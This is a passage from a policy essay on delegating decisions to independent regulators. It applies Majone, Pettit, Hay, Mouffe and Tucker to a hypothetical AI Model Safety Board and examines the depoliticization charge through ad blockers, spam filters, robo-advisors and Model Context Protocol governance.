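The company should therefore prepare if p is above 25%. But suppose the model will be ready two months before an election. The government could waive the test and give voters a popular product at once, while any harm would probably come after the vote. If the company's managers put the chance of enforcement at 20%, their expected loss from not preparing is only $40 million, so they don't prepare. An independent tester with no election to win might raise the chance to 90% and the expected loss to $180 million, and the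 company would prepare.

At the lower probability, the company does not prepare for the test, so the promise has failed before the minister decides whether to keep it. Waiving the test may then seem the kindest choice even to a well-meaning minister, because hospitals and businesses are waiting for the model. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. Gilardi (2002), in *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, traces the argument to a 1977 article by Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott, who showed that a government can do worse by adapting its policy to each new situation than by binding itself to a rule.

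Majone gives the example of American utilities, which cities usually regulated in the nineteenth century. A company could not easily move equipment it had already paid for, so politicians could win votes by forcing prices down, and companies that expected this would not invest. Between 1907 and 1922, nearly thirty states created utility commissions, and some economic historians think they did so to protect investment from the cities. Customers may have gained from better services, but the commissions also suited the companies.

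### Protecting public debate from elections

The philosopher Philip Pettit (2004) argues in *Depoliticizing Democracy* that government should act on considerations that people across society accept as relevant, and that electoral competition sometimes prevents this. For example, politicians who draw constituency boundaries can favor their own party. In the 1988 presidential campaign, George Bush attacked Michael Dukakis over a terrible crime committed by a Massachusetts prisoner on furlough, although the state's crime figures compared well with those elsewhere. A small group that would lose a lot from a new airport can also organize better than a large group whose members would each gain a little.

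Pettit would give such decisions to bodies at arm's length from politicians. Parliament would keep "hands-off" control, so it could change a body's rules but would not make each decision. These bodies need not consist of experts, so taking a decision away from politicians can give the public a more direct role in it. For disputes like the one over the airport, he suggests having about 300 randomly chosen citizens study and discuss the question before an opinion poll.

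Pettit concedes that handing decisions to experts is undemocratic if democracy means that the people's collective will should prevail. He prefers to think of democracy as a way to make government follow the reasons people share. Elections help, because politicians compete to find policies that voters support. But a majority or a well-connected elite can still present its own interest as everyone's, so people also need courts, tribunals and ombudsmen to hear their challenges. Pettit compares citizens to newspaper editors, who do not write the articles but can send them back.

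The difficulty is that somebody has to say what the shared reasons require. In one example, Pettit asks readers to assume that legal, regulated brothels serve the common good better than a ban. He then treats politicians who appeal to voters' moral objections as an obstacle to good policy. Opponents of prostitution would reject the assumption. Similarly, some people object to AI that replaces human artists. A board that dismissed their objection as a private ideal, while counting cheaper entertainment as a public benefit, would be making a political choice.

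### Voters who give up and voters who get angry

In *Why Westminster must put its house in order*, Hay (2007) argues that politicians who delegate teach voters to despise politics. He quotes Lord Falconer, a British cabinet minister, who said in 2003 that power should lie "increasingly not with politicians" but with the people best fitted to use it. If politicians say this about themselves, Hay argues, voters can hardly be blamed for losing interest. An election then only selects people who will hand the decisions to somebody else.

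The commitment argument assumes that politicians will put their re-election first. Hay's *Why We Hate Politics* (2007) connects that assumption with public choice theory, which became influential in political science in the 1960s and 1970s and later in government. The more people believe the assumption, the more reasonable it is for them to stop taking part in politics, which is a problem for the commitment argument. But Hay does not oppose all regulators. He writes that no company can afford to protect the environment alone unless it is confident that its competitors will do the same, and his example of a political solution is an environmental agency that binds them all. AI companies describe their own race in much the same way. Hay criticizes politicians who avoid hard decisions, so his criticism applies less to a legislature that publicly sets a limit and creates an agency to enforce it.

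Mouffe predicts that parties converging on the center will produce anger as well as apathy. In *Democratic Politics and Conflict*, she writes that people may then turn to conflicts over nationality or religion, and that right-wing populists gain support because they alone seem to offer a choice. To show that political alternatives matter, she compares the Occupy protests in France and Germany. The movement was almost insignificant in France, while Germany had several protest camps despite its better economic conditions. She thinks this was because young people in France still had radical parties to vote for. The comparison is suggestive, but France and Germany differ in many other ways.

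She thinks a democracy needs both consensus on its basic institutions and real disagreement about what its values mean and how to apply them. An AI regulator would fit this view better if parties campaigned on what limit it should enforce than if they all told voters that only the regulator was qualified to discuss it.

### Are the goals settled?

Delegation is easiest to defend when people agree on the goal. In *Why there is a Democratic Deficit in the EU*, Follesdal and Hix argue that Majone assumes too much agreement. He treats regulation as a way to correct market failures so that some people gain and nobody loses (a Pareto improvement). There would be little need to vote on such a change. But a six-month safety test for AI might protect one person from hackers and make another wait for a medical treatment. Follesdal and Hix think a democracy needs rival leaders who compete over the direction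 of policy, and that this competition distinguishes it from an "enlightened form of benevolent authoritarianism".

Majone partly answers them. He writes that a regulator's decision may have serious effects outside its own field, as when an environmental measure puts people out of work, and that only elected politicians should resolve the resulting conflict of values. He also thinks overruling a regulator should be neither too easy nor too difficult. In Germany, the economics minister could approve a merger that the Cartel Office had rejected, but first had to get the opinion of another independent body. This made interference obvious and politically damaging, so ministers rarely overruled the office. In contrast, changing the status of the European Central Bank generally requires every member state to agree to amend a treaty, which Majone thinks leaves the bank with too little accountability.

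### What would persuade each side?

The commitment argument for delegation loses most of its force if politicians don't relax rules before elections and companies behave the same whether or not an independent body enforces them. Gilardi tested a related claim by scoring the formal independence of 33 regulators in seven European countries. He found that the need for credibility explained a good deal of the variation. For example, Britain's telecommunications regulator scored 0.74 and its Food Standards Agency 0.41. This finding helps explain why governments delegate, but it doesn't show whether the independent regulators did a better job.

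Hay's case would be stronger if political participation fell more in countries whose governments delegated decisions than in similar countries whose governments did not, and weaker if people kept arguing about delegated decisions, as the Herceptin campaigners did. Wood (2022) argues in *Depoliticisation, governance and political participation* that both depoliticization and repoliticization are happening, because some traditional forms of participation have declined while new ones have emerged.

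If Mouffe is right, populists should do better where the main parties have stopped offering alternatives. Voigt's *Non-Majoritarian Institutions* discusses the evidence for a narrower claim, that unelected bodies strengthen populists. It also proposes a way to classify these bodies because they differ. Classifying them is sensible, since voters may resent a central bank but hardly notice an electoral commission.

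Evidence cannot settle the whole disagreement. Pettit might accept a board that gave better reasons than ministers did, but someone who thinks the people's will should prevail could still object.

### Tucker's conditions

Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, defends independent central banks but thinks technocracy "should retreat a bit". Tucker (2018), in *Unelected Power*, agrees with Majone that expertise alone does not justify independence, because experts could publish their advice and leave the decision to a politician. He doesn't think the need to keep long-term promises is enough either. In The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, he points out that every part of government has trouble keeping such promises, so the same argument could justify delegating almost everything.

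Tucker also asks whether the public agrees on the goal. He would let an independent agency pursue financial stability, since almost everyone wants to avoid financial crises, but he would not give one the same freedom over environmental policy, where people disagree deeply.

Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints his seven criteria for whether to delegate and five sets of rules for how to do it. They include a real problem of commitment and tools that experts confidently expect to work. The rest can be condensed into a checklist:

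1. The legislature sets a clear goal after public debate. Public preferences about it are fairly stable, and outsiders can check the agency's progress. If there are several goals, the legislature ranks them.
2. The agency has limited discretion. It publishes the principles it will follow, restricts people's freedom no more than the goal requires, and cannot impose ruinous fines.
3. The agency makes no major choices about distribution or society's values, and does not significantly shift political power.
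4. The agency explains itself publicly and releases enough information for others to judge its work.
5. Elected politicians can change or end the arrangement. The law states openly how they may overrule the agency, if at all, and what happens in an emergency.

### A regulator that can say no

Imagine a Model Safety Board that can stop a company from training or releasing a model, a power that existing AI safety institutes lack. Its seven members serve long, staggered terms and have one vote each. No single politician can appoint them all. The legislature has told the board to prevent AI models from giving amateurs serious help with biological weapons.

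Hardly anyone wants amateurs to have that help, so this goal comes close to meeting the first condition. An instruction to make AI "safe and beneficial" would not, because the board would have to decide what counts as a benefit and how much safety to give up for it. Tucker criticizes the US Securities and Exchange Commission's instructions for a similar reason. The commission must protect investors, keep markets fair and help companies raise capital, and a new chair can change which of these takes priority.

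| Task | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Measure whether a model helps amateurs with a dangerous procedure | Passes | This is a question of fact, and outside experts can check the method. |
| Judge whether a company ran its tests properly | Passes | The board can publish a standard and apply it to every company. |
| Block a model that exceeds a limit set by the legislature | Passes with safeguards | The company needs reasons and a way to appeal, and the block should last no longer than necessary. |
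| Decide how much risk to accept for how much benefit | Fails | Different people bear the risk and receive the benefit, and they may value them differently. |
| Decide whether companies may build AI that could replace most workers | Fails | This would change the distribution of income and political power. |
| Take on new powers in an emergency | Fails without approval | Elected politicians should grant any extension openly. |

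Even with the tasks that pass, the board could not always be confident that its tools would work, because tests of AI models are fairly new. Blocking a model could also cost a small company more than a fine would, and Tucker objects to fines that ruin companies. The board would need to consider milder remedies first, such as requiring better safeguards.

Secrecy is another problem. Tucker complains that banking supervisors usually cannot publish what they know about a bank, so legislators cannot judge their work until a bank has failed. He calls this a "trust us" regime. The board would have a similar problem if its test results could help someone make a weapon. It could publish its votes and general reasons, and show the details privately to a legislative committee, but the public would then have to trust the committee.

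The hardest case would be a model that helps researchers design medicines but also makes a biological attack slightly more likely. The board could estimate both effects, but it could not determine by testing how to weigh one against the other. Tucker's useful answer to the equivalent problem in finance is that politicians should choose or approve how resilient the financial system needs to be, and the agency should then work toward that standard. According to Money and Banking, he suggests that lawmakers could express the standard as a limit on the expected frequency of crises like the one in 2008.

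A legislature could do something similar for AI. The board would publish several possible limits with the likely consequences of each, and legislators would debate them and vote. They would need information about benefits as well as dangers. Fourie (2025) argues in *Deciding How to Respond* that the EU's AI Act lacks a way to assess the two together, and that AI policy is contested enough to need deliberation as well as technical assessment.

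The vote would still leave some value judgments to make, such as whether "serious help" means that a model doubles an amateur's chance of success or raises it by a tenth. If the legislature left this open, the board would be choosing how much risk to accept while appearing only to measure it. Tucker acknowledges that there is no neat line between politics and administration. The board should therefore send such definitions back to the legislature for approval, and ministers should be able to overrule the board publicly, as in the German merger cases.

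To show that delegating a decision to an unelected board is wrong, a critic needs to identify what the board is deciding and which condition it fails to meet. It is not enough that the board is unelected. Leaving the decision with politicians does not necessarily make it more democratic. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to restrict its models in June 2026, the officials answered to an elected president, but the public could not read their reasons.

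## How could the charge of depoliticization be tested?

A researcher can test the charge by picking one choice and comparing how easily people could challenge it before and after it became a technical rule. If challenges are just as easy afterward, the charge fails for that choice. In the closest existing test, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026, *Agentic AI*) compare four kinds of software that promised to serve their users, then apply the results to the main standard for connecting AI agents to outside services.

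### A charge that cannot lose

Critics sometimes make the charge in a form that no evidence could refute. They say that officials who discuss AI in technical language are hiding the politics. But if officials discuss it politically, as American candidates did in 2026, the same critics say the real politics lies elsewhere, perhaps in who owns the companies.

Evidence supports a theory only if it would be less likely if the theory were false. Suppose engineers use technical language 95% of the time, whether or not anyone is trying to avoid an argument. A researcher who finds technical language then learns nothing about whether anyone is trying to avoid an argument. Studies of frames in policy documents have this problem when they treat wording alone as evidence of depoliticization.

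Flinders and Buller had already warned against stretching the concept like this. If a safety test, a protest against the test and a summit about inequality all count as depoliticization, a reader learns nothing about any of them from the word. Flinders and Buller's idea of a tool makes the charge easier to test, because a committee or a rule usually has a starting date. A researcher can compare what people were able to do before that date with what they can do now.

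### Four histories

Gamba and colleagues chose technologies old enough for other researchers to have studied them thoroughly. They also wanted the histories to range from lasting community control to none.

Ad blockers began with the most community control. Volunteers maintained EasyList, a public list of what to block, and anyone who disagreed could argue for a change or copy the list and run a different version. In 2017 the Coalition for Better Ads, whose founders included Google, published standards for unacceptable ads. Filter-list volunteers and consumer groups had no formal place in the coalition. From 2019 Google's Chrome browser enforced the standards for all its users.

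Google also redesigned the interface that Chrome extensions use, in a change called Manifest V3. Extensions could previously inspect and cancel each request a web page made. Now they must give Chrome their rules in advance, and Google limits the number of rules. Chrome still allows ad blockers, but they can do less than before. Firefox kept the older interface, and the ad blocker uBlock Origin still works fully there.

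Recommender systems choose the videos in a YouTube feed or the products in an Amazon search. Companies controlled the data, computers and ranking goals from the start, so these systems never had a period of community control. Around 2012 YouTube stopped relying mainly on clicks and began to favor videos that people watched for longer. Watch time may be a better sign of satisfaction, since misleading titles attract clicks, but longer viewing also brings in more advertising money.

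A robo-advisor asks customers a few questions, puts them in a risk category and invests their money accordingly. Researchers who audited these services between about 2018 and 2020 found that some questions had no effect on the category, and that customers in the same category could get very different portfolios. European rules forced firms to show how they judged risk, but the firms kept much of their discretion in designing the questionnaires and default investments. American regulators proposed extending conflict-of-interest rules to the algorithms, then withdrew the plan in 2025 after the industry opposed it.

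In the early years of spam filtering, volunteers published lists of internet addresses that sent spam. Mail administrators argued in public about who belonged on the lists, and a listed sender could ask to be removed. Spammers then began sending from large networks of hijacked home computers, and providers turned to software that learned to recognize spam by analyzing enormous numbers of messages. Only the largest providers had enough data to do this well. The industry now coordinates standards in a group that restricts its membership and keeps its proceedings private. People receive much less spam, but a small organization whose newsletter goes to the junk folder may never find out why.

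### Better results, less say

Gamba and colleagues' main finding, drawn from the spam case, is that users' results can improve while people's organized capacity to contest the rules declines. They think three conditions sustain that capacity. Outsiders need to be able to get enough information, without the company's help, to judge what the software should do. They also need somewhere to apply that judgment that the company does not control, and a formal way to challenge decisions.

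The best evidence for the second condition is the difference between Chrome and Firefox. The same volunteers maintain the same lists for both browsers, but the lists work fully only in Firefox. The case also shows that good results don't always require central control, because uBlock Origin on Firefox blocks far more advertising than Chrome's built-in standards do.

Gamba and colleagues consider several rival explanations. One is that spam filtering was an arms race that better software won. They accept that the software was better, but reply that its success also removed the public information and shared lists that organized challenges had depended on. Google defended Manifest V3 on grounds of security and speed, and the speed argument had some merit, since about 90% of EasyList's blocking rules did nothing in typical browsing. People might also have chosen today's recommender systems in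 the market, but YouTube never offered them a competing system. Gamba and colleagues conclude that each rival may explain a particular moment, but none explains the pattern across all four cases. Expecting one rival to explain all four is demanding, because each case may have a different cause.

The main finding also depends heavily on the example of spam, where the people who benefited were partly different from those who lost out. Ordinary users got cleaner inboxes, while mail administrators and small senders lost influence. Most users had never taken part in the arguments over blocklists, so it is misleading to say that they gained a better product and lost their say.

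What Gamba and colleagues call "nested re-embedding" also makes the charge difficult to test. When regulators open a choice to challenge, companies may move it to a lower technical level that the regulators do not reach, as robo-advisors did with their questionnaires. But a critic could use the idea to dismiss any reform, since there is always a lower level to point to. Critics should therefore have to identify the level and show that somebody moved the choice there.

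Gamba and colleagues say they would revise their account if people readily reversed this kind of closure in several respects at once, or if organized challenge lasted without the conditions they describe. Applying the first criterion requires a numerical threshold for "readily". They also drew the conditions from the same four histories, so testing those conditions requires new cases.

### The rules for AI agents

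Gamba and colleagues' new case is the Model Context Protocol, a standard way for AI agents to use outside services such as a company's files or an online shop. Anthropic released it in November 2024. A year later, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported it, and 10,000 active servers offered services through it, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) blog. Anthropic then donated the protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, which it had founded with OpenAI and the payments company Block. The foundation is part of the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source software.

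The protocol's maintainers decide what counts as a tool an agent may use and how an agent gets permission to use someone's data. Gamba and colleagues argue that aligning an agent with its user cannot settle these questions, because an agent can only do what the protocol and its provider allow. They also worry about how quickly the protocol got a permanent institutional home, which took thirteen months. By comparison, EasyList's volunteers had five years before the first industry program for acceptable ads, and the early spam blocklists had eight before the industry group formed.

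They write that anyone can comment on proposed changes but "the outcomes are decided by membership tier". The current documents do not support this. Membership tier affects representation on the Agentic AI Foundation's board, which controls the budget and approves new projects but does not decide what goes into the protocol. The foundation guarantees a board seat to each of its eight Platinum members, whose dues are at least $350,000. Gold members pay at least $200,000 and share a seat.

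Under the Model Context Protocol's governance rules, two Lead Maintainers can veto any technical decision, and they appoint and remove the Core Maintainers, who vote on proposals. These positions belong to individuals, not to their employers. Soria Parra (2025) explained in *Model Context Protocol Governance* that this was meant to "prevent capture by any single organization". The separation is incomplete, however, because David Soria Parra is himself one of the two Lead Maintainers, and Nalley (2026) identifies him as an Anthropic employee in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*. Nick Cooper of OpenAI is both a Core Maintainer and a member of the foundation's board, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Governing Board* page.

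Gamba and colleagues are therefore wrong about who decides, but even fewer parties make the final decision than they describe. They are right that users have no vote. Consumer Reports, an American product-testing organization, joined the foundation as an Associate member in 2026. Associates pay nothing and can join working groups, but they have no vote and no representative on the board.

Consumer Reports said it joined because today's technical standards will determine "whose interests those systems ultimately serve". This suggests technical language has not hidden the political choice from everyone, although a consumer organization is more likely than most people to notice it.

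### Four questions, asked twice

The four histories suggest a simple test, which their authors do not set out themselves. A researcher picks a choice and the date when it took technical form, then answers four questions for the periods before and after:

1. **Who decides?** Record the people with the final say, who appointed them and who employs them.
2. **Are alternatives stated?** Look for published options and the reasons for rejecting them.
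3. **Who has standing to object?** Count only people whose objection somebody has to answer. A comment box is not enough.
4. **What does reversal cost?** Include the time, the money and the number of people who would have to agree.

The charge gains support if fewer people have control or can object, if alternatives disappear, or if decisions become harder to reverse. The researcher should decide in advance how to weigh mixed results. For the protocol, a suitable date is July 2025, when Soria Parra proposed its first formal governance rules.

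| Question | Before July 2025 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Much the same hierarchy, working informally | Two Lead Maintainers have the final say, and Core Maintainers vote |
| Are alternatives stated? | Outsiders could not clearly see how decisions were made | Proposals are public, and some list the options their authors rejected |
| Who has standing to object? | No defined route | Anyone can submit a proposal, and its author can appeal if a working group closes it; users have no separate right to object to harm |
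| What does reversal cost? | No formal policy on removing features, and fewer services to change at first | At least 12 months' notice before removal, and thousands of services to update |

The second and third answers have improved. The Model Context Protocol's guidelines for working groups include a right of appeal, which Gamba and colleagues overlook when they write that nobody affected can contest the outcome of a proposal. The right is narrow, however, because appeals go to the Core Maintainers, and a shopper whose agent favors certain merchants would have to write a proposal before being able to appeal.

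The procedure for amending the project's governance is its least open part. Soria Parra (December 2025) proposed in *Governance Succession and Amendment Procedures* that only Lead Maintainers could suggest amendments, which two-thirds of the Core Maintainers would then have to approve. He also listed the alternatives he had rejected. He thought elections for new leaders would be slow and disruptive, and that letting any maintainer propose amendments could make the governance unstable. He considered a 30-day comment period excessive and chose a minimum of five days, which is enough for engineers who follow the project every week but might be too short for a consumer group that doesn't.

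Reversal has become harder mainly because so many people use the protocol. The maintainers can still make large changes. The July 2026 version, which the Model Context Protocol (2026) blog describes as the largest revision since launch, removed the sessions that many existing services relied on. Anyone may also copy and alter the protocol, because its license is open, but an altered version is of little use unless ChatGPT, Claude and the other main AI applications support it.

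The protocol contains hundreds of choices, so the test works better on one at a time. The sampling feature, for example, lets an outside service have the user's own AI application run a language model for it. The Agentic AI Foundation's comparison of the old and new versions lists sampling as proposed for removal and advises services to call a model directly. Removing it would simplify the protocol, but it would also move the choice of model, and probably the bill, from the user's side to the service's. A researcher could check whether anyone raised this shift during the discussion and whether the maintainers had to answer.

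The protocol's governance is more open than it was in early 2025, but it has stayed in private hands throughout. It never left the private sphere on Hay's ladder, so there was no public control to remove. The case Gamba and colleagues describe is better called a failure to politicize, and the same is true of recommender systems. They may still be right that users deserve a vote. They point out that the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the development of internet standards, already tells designers to favor end users when interests conflict.

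### What rival explanations predict

If people do lose the ability to challenge a choice, depoliticization is only one possible explanation. The industry may have gained influence over the officials who regulate it (regulatory capture). Engineers may have chosen the option because it was the one that worked (honest technical need). Politicians, journalists and the public can deal with only a few issues at a time, and may have moved on to others (ordinary agenda-setting).

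| Explanation | What should happen after the choice becomes technical | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Depoliticization | People who still object have fewer ways to do so, and must first show that there was a choice | They succeed as often as before |
| Regulatory capture | People can object openly, but officials keep siding with the industry | Officials often rule against the industry's interests |
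| Honest technical need | People who offer an alternative that works as well can get it adopted | Decision-makers reject alternatives that independent engineers rate as equally good |
| Ordinary agenda-setting | Objections fade with public attention and succeed again when it returns | Attention returns, but nobody has to answer the objections |

More than one of these explanations can be true at once. Spam filters trained on private data met a real technical need and also made their criteria harder to challenge. Proof that people made a choice for good technical reasons does not refute the charge of depoliticization, which concerns what others can do about the choice afterward. Regulatory capture is the least useful rival explanation for the protocol, because no regulator is involved and the companies' employees write the rules themselves.

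Researchers could separate the explanations by comparing two similar projects, only one of which adopts a technical rule. Suppose that in both projects 40 of every 100 objections originally led to a change. Afterward the figure falls to 10 in the project with the new rule and to 30 in the other:

(10 − 40) − (30 − 40) = −20

The rule would then account for 20 points of the 30-point fall, if nothing else affected only one of the projects. The remaining 10 points might reflect a general loss of interest, as agenda-setting predicts. Chrome and Firefox are a real pair that could be compared this way, though they also have different owners and numbers of users.

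Another study could use the protocol's public records. Independent engineers could rate past proposals without knowing who wrote them. If the ratings predicted which proposals the maintainers accepted, technical need would be a good explanation for the decisions. If equally good proposals succeeded more often when their authors worked for Platinum members, the companies would appear to have undue influence, even though there is no regulator for them to capture. The study would miss proposals that people never wrote because they expected to lose, so the researchers would also need to interview consumer groups and small developers.

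A security failure could help test agenda-setting. If an agent used the protocol to empty thousands of bank accounts, the public would suddenly care about its permission rules. Researchers could then see whether people outside the maintainers' circle got an answer or were only allowed to comment.

An experiment could test whether technical language itself discourages objections. Half the participants would read about a rule as part of a specification, and the rest would read about the same rule as one of two options the designers had considered. To measure whether participants noticed a choice, the researchers would ask both groups whether anyone could have chosen differently and whether they would want a say. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments instead measured whether attention to one danger reduced concern about another.

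For AI safety, the hardest part of testing the charge will often be finding out what happened before a rule existed, because companies made many of the earlier decisions in private. Researchers could therefore record now who decides whether to release a model and who can object, then check again a year after any law like the one Amodei proposes takes effect.
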